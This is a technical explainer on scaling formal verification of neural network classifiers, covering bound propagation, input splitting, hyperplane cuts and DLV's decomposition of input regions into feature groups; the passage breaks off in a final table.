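# Decomposing high-dimensional input regions to scale neural network verification

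## What a neural network verifier checks, and why many inputs make it hard

Neural network verification means proving that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this because each test covers one input, and the sets of interest usually contain infinitely many. Verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, work well when only a few input variables vary, but much worse when hundreds or thousands do. One response is to break the large set into pieces small enough to check separately. Whether these checks prove correctness on the whole set depends on how the pieces combine.

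### Robustness as a positive margin

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers, the dimensions of the input, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A 28 by 28 pixel grey image, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 dimensions. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072, because each pixel has three values. The network computes the scores in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum $u$ through an activation function. Verification research usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

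A classifier that does well on test data can still fail on an input that hardly differs from one it classifies correctly. Such an input is called an adversarial example. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a green traffic light that a strong network classifies as red after one pixel is changed. The survey's definition also requires that a person would still classify the altered input the same way as the original. A verifier can't check human judgment, so it uses a small distance from the original input as a rough substitute. If the allowed distance is too large, the altered input may differ so much that a new answer is reasonable, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) points out.

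Let $x_0$ be the original input and $c$ its correct class. The margin at any input $x$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x).$$

The network classifies $x$ correctly when the margin $m(x)$ is positive. Local robustness on a region $R$ around $x_0$ means that $m(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in $R$. A proof of local robustness around one image does not establish robustness around another.

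This turns verification into a minimisation problem, which is how *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) states it. If the smallest margin anywhere in $R$ is positive, the network is robust there. Showing this doesn't require the exact minimum, only a provable lower bound that is above zero, and much of the field consists of ways to compute such bounds.

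### Boxes, balls and few-pixel regions

Three shapes of region are common. In a box, each dimension may move up to a distance $\varepsilon$ from its original value, independently of the others. A Euclidean ball contains every input within a given straight-line distance of $x_0$. In a few-pixel region, any $t$ pixels may take any permitted value while the rest keep their original values.

Only the box is a product of one-dimensional intervals. For two inputs, both originally 0 and confined to values between −1 and 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the box with $\varepsilon = 1$, the ball of radius 1, and the few-pixel region with $t = 1$. The point (1, 1) belongs only to the box. In the ball and the few-pixel region, how much one input can change depends on how much the other has changed, so giving a separate range for each input does not describe the region.

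Few-pixel regions are especially hard to verify. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, describe them as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of $t$ pixels. For $t = 2$, a three-pixel image gives three planes and an MNIST image gives 306,936. The smallest box containing all the pieces is the entire input space, and no useful classifier gives the same answer everywhere in it. Running an ordinary verifier on that box therefore usually fails, which is why specialised few-pixel verifiers exist.

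A region can hold some dimensions fixed. The dimensions that vary are its free dimensions, and there can be far fewer of them than there are inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark that uses one large image classifier, with regions that range from a single altered pixel to all 150,528 input values. The intervals of a box can also differ in width. For a collision-avoidance network, one input might be the other aircraft's speed, anywhere from 0 to 500 miles per hour, and another might be an angle.

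### Exact solving and bound propagation

A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown". A verifier that relies on sampling can be unsound. For example, SobolBox, one of the tools described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, evaluates the network at many well-spread points and searches near the extremes. If it finds no violation, it can report with high confidence that the property holds, but this is not a proof, because a violation may lie between the points.

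Soundness also has a practical limit. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so "safe" often means safe for the idealised network. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules for checking counterexamples, partly because of this rounding, but they concede that cases very close to the boundary still depend on numerical details.

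Exact solving is the older of the two main approaches. A ReLU has two states: active, when it passes its input through, and inactive, when it returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse. The trouble is that $N$ ReLUs have up to $2^N$ combinations of states. Satisfiability solvers search these combinations by logic, ruling out groups of them as contradictions appear. Mixed-integer solvers do the same job with a yes-or-no variable $t$ for each ReLU. If $u$ is the neuron's input, $z$ its output and $M$ a number larger than either can reach in size, four inequalities capture the neuron exactly:

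$$z \ge u, \quad z \ge 0, \quad z \le u + Mt, \quad z \le M(1 - t).$$

Setting $t = 0$ forces $z = u$, and setting $t = 1$ forces $z = 0$. The solver then looks for an input in the region with a margin of zero or less. If none exists, the property holds. The method is sound and complete in theory, though *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that heuristics inside the solvers can break soundness. The method is also slow on large networks. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids steep growth in worst-case running time. Huang and colleagues report hardness results in terms of both the number of hidden neurons and the number of input dimensions.

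Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts with the interval of each input and works layer by layer to the output, using the limits from one layer to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron in the next. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of values with positive weights and the lower limits of values with negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, the proof is finished.

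*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses a small network to show that such limits can be valid but too loose to use. The inputs are the distance $x$ to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach $y$, between 1 and 5. Two hidden ReLU neurons compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$. The output is a steering angle, equal to the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the property to prove is that it never exceeds 20.

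- The left neuron lies between $2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 1 = 11$ and $2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 5 = 27$.
- The right neuron lies between $4 + 1 = 5$ and $6 + 5 = 11$.
- The output therefore lies between $11 - 11 = 0$ and $27 - 5 = 22$.

The upper limit of 22 is valid, but the output never reaches it. The left neuron reaches 27 only at $x = 6, y = 5$, and the right neuron drops to 5 only at $x = 4, y = 1$. Interval arithmetic combines these two extremes as though the neurons had separate inputs. Both sums are positive throughout the region, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is $x + 2y$, which ranges from 6 to 16. The property holds by a wide margin, but plain intervals cannot prove it.

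A verifier can reduce this overestimation in two ways. It can carry a formula in $x$ and $y$ through the layers instead of numbers, which gives the exact range in this example. Wang and colleagues measured an 85.67% reduction in overestimation from doing this in their verifier, ReluVal. It can also split the region and bound each part separately. Halving the interval of $y$ gives output bounds of 2 to 16 for the lower half and 6 to 20 for the upper half, which together prove the property.

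When a ReLU neuron's input $u$ can be either negative or positive, no single linear formula gives its output exactly, so verifiers such as CROWN enclose the ReLU between two lines. If $u$ ranges from −2 to 4, the upper line rises from 0 at $u = -2$ to 4 at $u = 4$. At $u = 0$ this line is at 4/3, while the true output is 0. Errors of this size at many neurons can push the lower limit on the margin below zero even when the network is robust.

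Branching removes the errors a few at a time. The verifier picks an ambiguous neuron and creates two subproblems, one with $u \ge 0$ and one with $u \le 0$. The ReLU is a straight line in each, so the bounds tighten. Subproblems with a positive lower limit are finished, and the verifier splits the rest again. A subproblem with no ambiguous neurons is linear and can be solved exactly, so this procedure, called branch-and-bound, can be complete. A verifier can also branch by halving an input's interval, as in the steering example. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes input splitting as suited to low-dimensional control tasks.

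The two approaches have converged. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the leading current complete verifiers, including those built on satisfiability solvers, as forms of branch-and-bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs bound propagation and branching on graphics processors and adds mixed-integer solving for smaller networks.

### What extra dimensions cost

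Testing a network on a grid of inputs becomes infeasible as the number of input dimensions grows. With ten values per dimension, two dimensions give 100 points. Five dimensions, as in the collision-avoidance networks that many verifiers use as a benchmark, give 100,000, and a 28 by 28 image gives $10^{784}$. Even that many evaluations would leave the inputs between the grid points unchecked. Cutting the region into boxes covers every input, but halving each dimension's interval once produces 4 boxes for two dimensions and $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, for the image.

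One pass of bound propagation avoids this explosion because it handles the whole box at once, with only a few multiplications per weight. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the work in the first layer. However, the method loses precision. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, where one neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_1 - x_2$, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4. The gap grows with the number of inputs. If there are $n$ inputs, and one neuron computes $x_1$ plus all the others while the second computes $x_1$ minus all the others, the true range is still −2 to 2, but the interval bound is $-2n$ to $2n$, or −1,568 to 1,568 for 784 inputs.

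Carrying formulas through the layers solves the problem in this case because it contains no ReLU. In networks with ReLUs, extra input dimensions make verification harder by making more neurons ambiguous. Over a box, the input of a first-layer neuron can move up or down by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the free dimensions. If each weight has size 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then with 10 free dimensions the input moves by at most 0.05, so a neuron whose input is 1 at the center of the box stays active throughout. With 784 free dimensions the input can move by 3.92, and the same neuron may be active or inactive. Each ambiguous neuron adds approximation error and may need to be split, and each split can double the number of cases to check. Better branching and bounding have allowed verifiers to handle harder problems, yet *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based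 Certified Training* (2026) describes challenging properties as often infeasible to verify within reasonable computing budgets.

This explains the appeal of working on a few dimensions at a time. If we divide the 784 pixels into 196 blocks of four, with ten values per pixel, each block has 10,000 combinations. All the blocks together have 1.96 million, which a computer can check quickly. But a box is the product of its blocks, so it also contains every input in which two or more blocks change at once. A check that varies one block while holding the others at their original values misses those inputs. Can checking several small regions still prove the property for the whole region, and if so, what has to be true of the network?

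## Cutting the region into smaller boxes

"Partitioning the input region" can mean sorting the dimensions into groups, so that each check varies only a few pixels. It can also mean cutting the ranges of the dimensions, so that one large box becomes many smaller boxes with the same number of dimensions but narrower intervals. This second method, called input splitting, is easier to justify because verifying every smaller box proves the property on the whole region for any network.

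### Why the pieces add up to a proof

Suppose the boxes $R_1, \dots, R_k$ together make up the region $R$. Then the smallest margin on $R$ is the smallest of the margins found on the pieces:

$$\min_{x \in R} m(x) = \min_{i} \; \min_{x \in R_i} m(x).$$

An adversarial example in $R$ has to lie in one of the boxes, so if every box is safe, $R$ is safe. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) built a strategy called Split-and-Conquer into the verifier Marabou. They state in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* that the strategy is sound and complete if the solver that checks the pieces is sound and complete and the pieces together cover the original problem. The pieces may overlap, which wastes work but can't make a "safe" verdict false.

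Split-and-Conquer also uses a time limit for each piece to determine when to cut. If the solver runs out of time, the strategy cuts that piece into four and allows 1.5 times as long for each part. The failed attempt is wasted, but Wu and colleagues prove that when the property holds, fewer than a quarter of the solver's attempts can time out. The pieces are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

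Smaller boxes are easier to verify because each neuron's input covers a narrower range. More ReLUs then stay in one state (active or inactive) throughout the box, and approximating the rest causes smaller errors. If a neuron's input runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the line that bounds the ReLU from above exceeds it by at most $-lu/(u-l)$. This maximum gap is 4/3 for a range of −2 to 4, and 2/3 for a range of −1 to 2.

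### The partitioning algorithm in VERAPAK

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier VERAPAK cuts boxes. VERAPAK keeps a queue of undecided boxes and passes them one at a time to an outside verification tool. If the tool returns "unknown", VERAPAK cuts the box, runs an attack tool on the pieces to search them for counterexamples, and puts the pieces back in the queue. If a box contains a counterexample that VERAPAK already knows, VERAPAK cuts the box to isolate that point in one piece and puts the other pieces back in the queue.

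The cutting algorithm takes a box, the number $M$ of dimensions to cut and the number $d$ of parts to cut each one into.

1. Rank the dimensions, usually widest first, and select the first $M$.
2. Start a list that contains only the original box.
3. Take the next selected dimension and divide its width by $d$ to get a step size.
4. Replace every box on the list with $d$ copies. In the selected dimension, the first copy covers the first step, the second copy covers the next step, and so on. All other dimensions keep their ranges.
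5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining selected dimensions.

Davis and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional box in which $x$ runs from 0 to 10 and $y$ from 0 to 8, with $d = 4$. The algorithm cuts $x$ first because it is wider, which gives four strips of width 2.5. It then cuts each strip into four along $y$. The resulting 16 boxes, each 2.5 by 2, exactly fill the original.

Cutting $M$ dimensions into $d$ parts each produces $d^M$ boxes. For an MNIST image, $d = 2$ and $M = 784$ give the $2^{784}$ boxes mentioned in the previous section. Cutting fewer dimensions produces fewer boxes, but each box keeps the region's full width in the uncut dimensions.

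An error in this code could drop part of the region and make a "safe" verdict false. Davis and colleagues therefore modelled the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with an automated proof checker. They proved that the algorithm returns exactly $d^M$ boxes, all inside the original, that their volumes add up to the original's, and that no two overlap except at their boundaries.

They also proved that VERAPAK's main loop stops. An interval of real numbers can be halved forever, but computer numbers have limited precision, and the proof takes $2^{-149}$ as the smallest distance between two of them. An interval of width 1 reaches that distance after 149 halvings. For 784 such intervals, this allows up to 116,816 cuts in a row, so the proof gives no useful limit on running time. Stopping also doesn't guarantee a verdict, because in the model's worst case the outside tools return "unknown"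 until no cuts remain.

The proofs rest on assumptions about the outside tools. If the verification tool returns "safe" or "unsafe" for a whole box, that result must be true of every point in the box. Any counterexample it returns must lie in the box and violate the property. The attack tool must return only points inside the box. Davis and colleagues also assumed, without proof, that the library function used to rank the dimensions sorts correctly.

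The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in Python with rounded numbers. To compare them, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violation of the proved properties. These tests allow for small rounding differences, so they could miss a very thin gap between two boxes. The study checks only the partitioning code and doesn't verify any network.

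### Choosing which dimension to cut

Whether a cut helps can depend on which dimension is cut. In the steering example from the previous section, halving the range of $y$ was enough to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Halving the range of $x$, which is narrower, gives upper limits of 20 and 21, so one of the two boxes needs another cut.

Here the simplest rule, cutting the widest dimension, gives the right choice. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that this rule takes little compute but ignores how the network depends on each input. A wide dimension may barely affect the output. Verifiers can choose better by using the coefficients that bound propagation already produces, which link each input to the output.

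The ReCIPH heuristic uses these coefficients. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the score that their verifier computes for each input dimension $i$:

$$\alpha_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}\,(\overline{x}_i - \underline{x}_i).$$

The term in brackets is the current width of dimension $i$, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the coefficient that links that dimension to output $j$. PyRAT cuts the dimension with the greatest estimated influence. For example, with a single output, a dimension of width 2 and coefficient 10 has an estimated influence of 20, while one of width 4 and coefficient 1 has an estimated influence of 4.

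*ReCIPH* (2022) reports up to one to two orders of magnitude fewer subproblems without extra computation. Its tests used ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and an industrial case. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, lists two further tests, one on a network that monitors the mooring lines of offshore platforms and one on a fairness benchmark. Durand presents the heuristic as a method for low-dimensional inputs.

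In results from Lemesle and colleagues, input splitting let PyRAT prove all four properties of the mooring-line network, which has seven inputs. Bound propagation alone proved none of them. With splitting, the proofs took about 95 seconds and used between 879 and 10,113 boxes per property. A more precise way of computing bounds needed at most 2,967 boxes per property but took about 140 seconds, because each box took longer to analyse. The network is so small that PyRAT could prove all four properties faster without splitting, in about 6 seconds, by passing an exact encoding of the network to a mixed-integer solver.

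### Cuts along slanted planes

All the cuts so far run parallel to an axis. The line between a neuron's active and inactive states usually doesn't. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show the problem with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

The output never exceeds 1. The second neuron changes state along the diagonal $x = y$, and one of the boxes contains the corner (1, 1) however finely a verifier cuts the square along its axes. If that box is a square with sides of length $h$, the enclosing line for the second neuron gives an upper limit of $1 + h/2$ on the output, which is above 1 for every $h$. A verifier that uses axis-parallel cuts and these bounds therefore never finishes the proof.

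One cut along the diagonal is enough. Where $y \ge x$, the second neuron is active and the output is $y$. Where $y \le x$, it is inactive and the output is $x$, so the output is at most 1 on both sides of the cut.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts in any number of dimensions. It selects an ambiguous neuron and places the cut using the linear formulas that bound that neuron's input. Deeper in the network the lower and upper formulas can differ, so a cut can produce three pieces: one where the neuron is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and one where its state remains unknown. The pieces are no longer boxes in the original coordinates, so DCut rotates the coordinates to align with the cut and uses linear programming to find the new ranges. It also records the neurons whose states it has already determined. In the example, the rotated box alone still gives an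 upper limit of 3/2. DCut then returns to the original coordinates with the second neuron fixed as active and obtains the limit of 1.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which cuts along the axes, in 93.53% of instances. In one instance, DCut finished with 64 verified pieces and ReluVal with 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances, because solving linear programs takes time. Hjort and Rezine tested it only on these five-input networks.

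In the earlier *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) divide the input region into the pieces on which the network is linear, so that no neuron is ambiguous within a piece, then verify each piece separately. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but they argue that trained networks have far fewer than the maximum.

### Discarding inputs that are already safe

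A verifier can also shrink a box without cutting it. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, repeatedly discard the inputs that the current bounds prove safe. They describe each input by coordinates $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ between −1 and 1 and carry formulas in these coordinates through the network. In their two-input example, one output equals

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_2,$$

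and a value of 3/2 or more is unsafe. An input can therefore be unsafe only if $\beta_1 - \beta_2 \ge 1$. This condition leaves a triangle in one corner of the square. The smallest box around it has $\beta_1$ between 0 and 1 and $\beta_2$ between −1 and 0, a quarter of the original area. The verifier computes new bounds on the smaller box, which may rule out more inputs. If none remain, the property holds. When ambiguous neurons add errors to the formula, the method allows for the largest possible error, so it never discards an unsafe input.

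Koller and colleagues combine this refinement with splitting on inputs or neurons. On ACAS Xu, it reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6%, from 1,611 to 652. On safenlp, a sentence-classification benchmark, the reduction was 65.3%. When there are few inputs, the extra computation can take more time than it saves. The average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds on ACAS Xu, from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on a four-input benchmark, and from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds on a two-input one.

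The refinement also helped on cora, an image benchmark, but only by finding more counterexamples. The number of decided instances rose from 72 to 146 out of 180, while the number of proofs stayed at 18.

### Why image verifiers branch on neurons

When many dimensions are free, each cut narrows a neuron's input range only slightly. The previous section considered a first-layer neuron with 784 free inputs, weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whose input could move by 3.92 in either direction. Halving the ranges of ten pixels creates 1,024 boxes, and in each of them the neuron's input can still move by 3.895. If only those ten pixels were free, the same cuts would halve the movement, from 0.05 to 0.025.

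Wu et al. and Lemesle et al. both compared input splitting with branching on neurons. Each row of the table shows how many properties one verifier proved with each method.

| Benchmark | Input dimensions | Verifier | Properties tested | Proved by input splitting | Proved by neuron branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | PyRAT | 60 | 58 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | PyRAT | 186 | 138 | 83 |
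| ACAS Xu | 5 | Marabou | 180 | 130 | 125 |
| TinyTaxiNet (runway images) | 128 or 2,048 | Marabou | 200 | 110 | 147 |
| MNIST | 784 | Marabou | 300 | 78 | 181 |
| CIFAR-100 (colour photographs) | 3,072 | PyRAT | 100 | 8 | 32 |

Input splitting works better with four or five inputs than with images. On MNIST, Marabou proved 140 properties on a single processor without Split-and-Conquer, but only 78 when it split the inputs and used eight processors. On CIFAR-100, PyRAT proved the same number of properties with input splitting as with no splitting at all.

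Branching on a neuron works better than input splitting on images because one neuron usually depends on many pixels. For a first-layer neuron, the two cases are the two sides of a slanted plane through the region, so one branch restricts many pixels together. Input splitting works better when there are far fewer inputs than ambiguous neurons, as in LinearizeNN, which has four inputs and up to 500 ambiguous neurons. Its effectiveness depends on the number of free dimensions, so it can still suit an image region in which only a few pixels vary, or one described by a single quantity such as a rotation angle.

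Most modern verifiers branch on neurons when they handle ReLU networks, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes. High-dimensional regions are still difficult, because every subproblem contains all the free pixels and there may be thousands of neurons to branch on. Even with neuron branching, PyRAT left 56 of the 100 CIFAR-100 properties undecided at a limit of 100 seconds each.

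## Splitting the region into groups of dimensions

The other kind of partition sorts the free dimensions into groups, called features, and each check varies only one group. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced this idea to neural network verification in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. The method is usually called *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, after their tool.

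Earlier verifiers encoded the whole network as one set of constraints and solved it exactly. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) traces this approach to Pulina and Tacchella, whose first case study was a network with one hidden layer of three neurons. Making their approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger. Reluplex, a solver from the same period as DLV, handled networks with 300 ReLUs, while Huang and colleagues counted 630,016 ReLUs in a network for MNIST digits.

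DLV runs the network on a finite set of altered inputs and checks that the class never changes, rather than encoding the whole network. One run takes little compute even for a large network, so the main difficulty is the number of alterations to try.

### Small steps through a region

The activation of an input $x$ at a layer is the list of values that $x$ produces there, one per neuron. At the input layer, it is $x$ itself. A DLV analysis can start at any layer. It selects some of the layer's dimensions and lets each range over an interval around its value in the activation, while the others stay fixed. The resulting region is a box, as in the previous sections, but its dimensions may be neurons instead of pixels. The network is safe on this region if every activation in it leads to the same class as $x$.

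Starting inside the network doesn't by itself make the problem smaller. In the digit classifier that Huang and colleagues tested, the first layer has 21,632 neurons, while the image has 784 pixels.

The region contains infinitely many activations, so DLV moves through it in steps, which Huang and colleagues call manipulations. A manipulation can in principle represent any change to an image, such as a scratch or a bad camera angle. In DLV's automatic mode, a step adds or subtracts a fixed amount $s$ in each of one or more free dimensions and leaves the rest unchanged. Two free dimensions allow $3^2 - 1 = 8$ steps: four that change one dimension and four that change both. With $n$ free dimensions, there are $3^n - 1$ steps.

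The start and end of a step are opposite corners of a box. If the step changes only one dimension, the box is a line segment. A diagonal step in two dimensions gives a square. From the point (0, 0) with $s = 1$, the four diagonal steps give four unit squares, which together fill the region where both dimensions run from −1 to 1. DLV's theory requires every part of the region to lie in the box of some step.

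A ladder is a chain of steps that starts at the original activation, never visits the same activation twice, and ends when the next step would leave the region. The theory covers all ladders, so the search branches on every permitted step from every activation it reaches.

Let $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the activations on a ladder, and let $\mathrm{diff}(a_t, a_{t+1})$ be 0 if two neighbours have the same class and 1 if they don't. The sum of these values is the number of class changes along the ladder. The region has zero variation if no ladder contains a class change:

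$$\max_{\text{ladders}} \; \sum_{t} \mathrm{diff}(a_t, a_{t+1}) = 0.$$

Every ladder starts at the original activation, so zero variation means that every activation the search visits has the original class.

### From the visited points to the whole region

Activations between the visited ones could still have another class. For example, a region might have one free dimension, with an original value of 1 and a range of 0 to 2. With $s = 1$, DLV visits 0, 1 and 2. If the class differs only between 1.3 and 1.6, the region has zero variation but isn't safe. Steps of 0.5 would find this class change at 1.5, but would miss one confined to the range between 1.1 and 1.4.

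Huang and colleagues address this with minimal manipulations. A step is minimal if every activation in its box has the same class as at least one of the step's ends. The two ends may have different classes, because the search detects that change anyway. In the example, the step from 1 to 2 isn't minimal, because 1.5 has a class that neither end has.

Two theorems relate the search to the region:

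- If the network is safe on the whole region, the region has zero variation, whatever steps the search uses. This follows at once, since every visited activation belongs to the region.
- If the region has zero variation and all the steps are minimal, the network is safe on the whole region.

To see why the second theorem holds, let $z$ be any activation in the region. The boxes cover the region, so $z$ lies in the box of some step. Because the variation is zero, both ends of that step have the original class. If $z$ had another class, it would differ from both ends, and the step would not be minimal. So $z$ also has the original class.

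It is hard to show that the steps are minimal. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and they justify using steps on the grounds that digital images are discrete. A stored pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so steps of one unit can reach every storable image. Even so, ten free grey pixels allow $256^{10}$ images, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. Unlike a pixel, a neuron in a hidden layer has no natural smallest step.

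*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls DLV sound and complete, and concludes that if the search finds no adversarial example, none exists for the region and set of manipulations considered. The result may not hold for other manipulations. In the example above, the network is safe with respect to steps of 1, even though an adversarial example lies at 1.5.

Later work replaced the assumption with a condition on the network. If a known constant limits how fast the scores can change with the input, a fine enough grid can't skip over a misclassified image. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a result of this kind, and Huang, Kroening and colleagues cite it in their survey as a way to guarantee minimality.

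### Moving to the next layer

DLV repeats the search deeper in the network to look for class changes it skipped. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) therefore describes DLV as a search for counterexamples in both the input space and the hidden layers.

A deeper search can use finer steps. Suppose the input $x$ in the one-dimensional example feeds a neuron that computes $2x$. A step from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$ moves the neuron's value from 2 to 4. If DLV takes steps of 1 in the neuron's value, it also visits 3, which corresponds to $x = 1.5$. The class is different there, so the deeper search finds the error that the first search skipped.

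For a result in the new layer to apply to the previous one, the new region must be large enough that mapping it back to the previous layer covers the previous region. DLV gradually enlarges the new region until Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, confirms that it meets this condition. A chain of steps in the new layer must also reproduce each step in the previous layer, ending exactly where that step ends. Huang and colleagues prove that zero variation in the new layer then implies zero variation in the previous one, because the new ladders visit every activation that the old steps reached, and possibly others in between.

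Reproducing the old steps exactly required new steps so small that there were too many of them. DLV uses a looser rule with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ (here a distance between activations, not the radius of an input region). The chain only has to end with a step whose box contains the target and whose two ends are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Under this rule, a chain can pass the target without visiting it, so the theorem, which assumes exact reproduction, doesn't apply. For the image networks, Huang and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and the initial step size to 1.

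They tried DLV on a small network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. The original point was (3.59, 1.11), and each coordinate could move by up to 1. With unit steps, DLV visited nine points: the original, the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides. All nine had the same class, although the curve crossed the square. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer and varied two of its neurons by up to 3.6 and 3.52. Mapped back to the input layer, one of the new points had the other class.

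DLV searches the network one layer at a time. If it finds no class change in a layer, it reports the network safe for that region and those steps, then moves to the next layer. It stops when it finds a misclassification or reaches the output.

### Turning a hidden activation back into an image

An altered activation in a hidden layer matters only if some input produces it. To find such an input, DLV works backwards one layer at a time. At each layer, it looks for an activation within that layer's region that produces the activation it already has for the following layer.

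DLV does this differently for each type of layer. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, DLV can apply the inverse directly. A ReLU has no inverse, so DLV uses Z3 to find one suitable activation among the many possible ones. For a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small block of neurons, DLV replaces the largest value and reuses the others from the original activation.

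DLV can use any input it finds this way to determine the class, because the later layers receive only the hidden activation and therefore give the same class to all inputs that share it. If the solver finds no input, DLV discards the activation. If it finds one that the network misclassifies, the user can inspect an actual image.

But the image may lie outside the region the user cares about. An error found in a hidden layer applies to the original input region only if some input in that region produces it. When an analysis starts in a hidden layer and the user hasn't specified an input region, Huang and colleagues accept any misclassified input that produces the altered activation.

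### Searching one feature at a time

Without splitting, the search has to combine changes in every free dimension. With 150 free dimensions and one step in each direction, the grid has $3^{150}$ points, or about $3.7 \times 10^{71}$. Meng and colleagues classify DLV as verification by discretisation and note that this approach simplifies the analysis especially for networks with relatively few input dimensions.

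To handle larger regions, DLV divides the free dimensions into features. Let the region allow dimension $p$ to range from $l_p$ to $u_p$, and let $G$ be one feature, meaning one group of free dimensions. The slice of $G$ through an activation $a$ is

$$S_G(a) = \{\, z : \; l_p \le z_p \le u_p \text{ for } p \in G, \;\; z_p = a_p \text{ for all other } p \,\}.$$

The dimensions in $G$ vary over their full ranges, and every other dimension keeps its value from $a$. Huang and colleagues call the slice itself a "feature".

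They define a partition by two requirements. No dimension may belong to two features, and the product of the features must equal the region. Read literally, the second requirement can't hold for the slices defined above, because each slice already contains a value for every dimension. The product makes sense only over the dimensions that each slice leaves free. If the features are $G_1, \dots, G_m$ and $R$ is the region in its free dimensions, the requirement becomes

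$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \; \prod_{p \in G_i} [l_p, u_p].$$

For example, suppose a region is a cube with three free dimensions, each running from −1 to 1, and the original activation is at (0, 0, 0). One feature contains the first two dimensions, and another contains the third. The first feature's slice through the original activation is the square where the third dimension is 0. The second feature's slice is the line segment where the first two dimensions are 0. Multiplying the square by the segment gives the cube, as the definition requires. But most of the cube, including the point (1, 1, 1), lies in neither slice.

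Given a partition, DLV chooses one activation for each feature and replaces the search of the whole region with two checks:

1. Every chosen activation has the same class as the original.
2. Every slice has zero variation.

The second check uses the same steps and ladders as before, but within a slice each step can change only the dimensions of one feature. The definition doesn't specify which activation to choose for each feature. That choice affects the search because DLV moves to the chosen activation before varying the next feature, so the next slice passes through that activation instead of the original.

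### How much smaller the search becomes

If the features contain $d_1, \dots, d_m$ dimensions and each dimension has two possible values, the full search covers $2^{d_1 + \dots + d_m}$ combinations. Searching one slice per feature covers only

$$2^{d_1} + 2^{d_2} + \dots + 2^{d_m}.$$

Splitting 30 dimensions into three groups of ten reduces the number of checks from 1,073,741,824 to $3 \times 1{,}024 = 3{,}072$. The table shows how both numbers grow as more groups of ten are added.

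| Free dimensions | Groups of ten | Checks for the whole region | Checks for one slice per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
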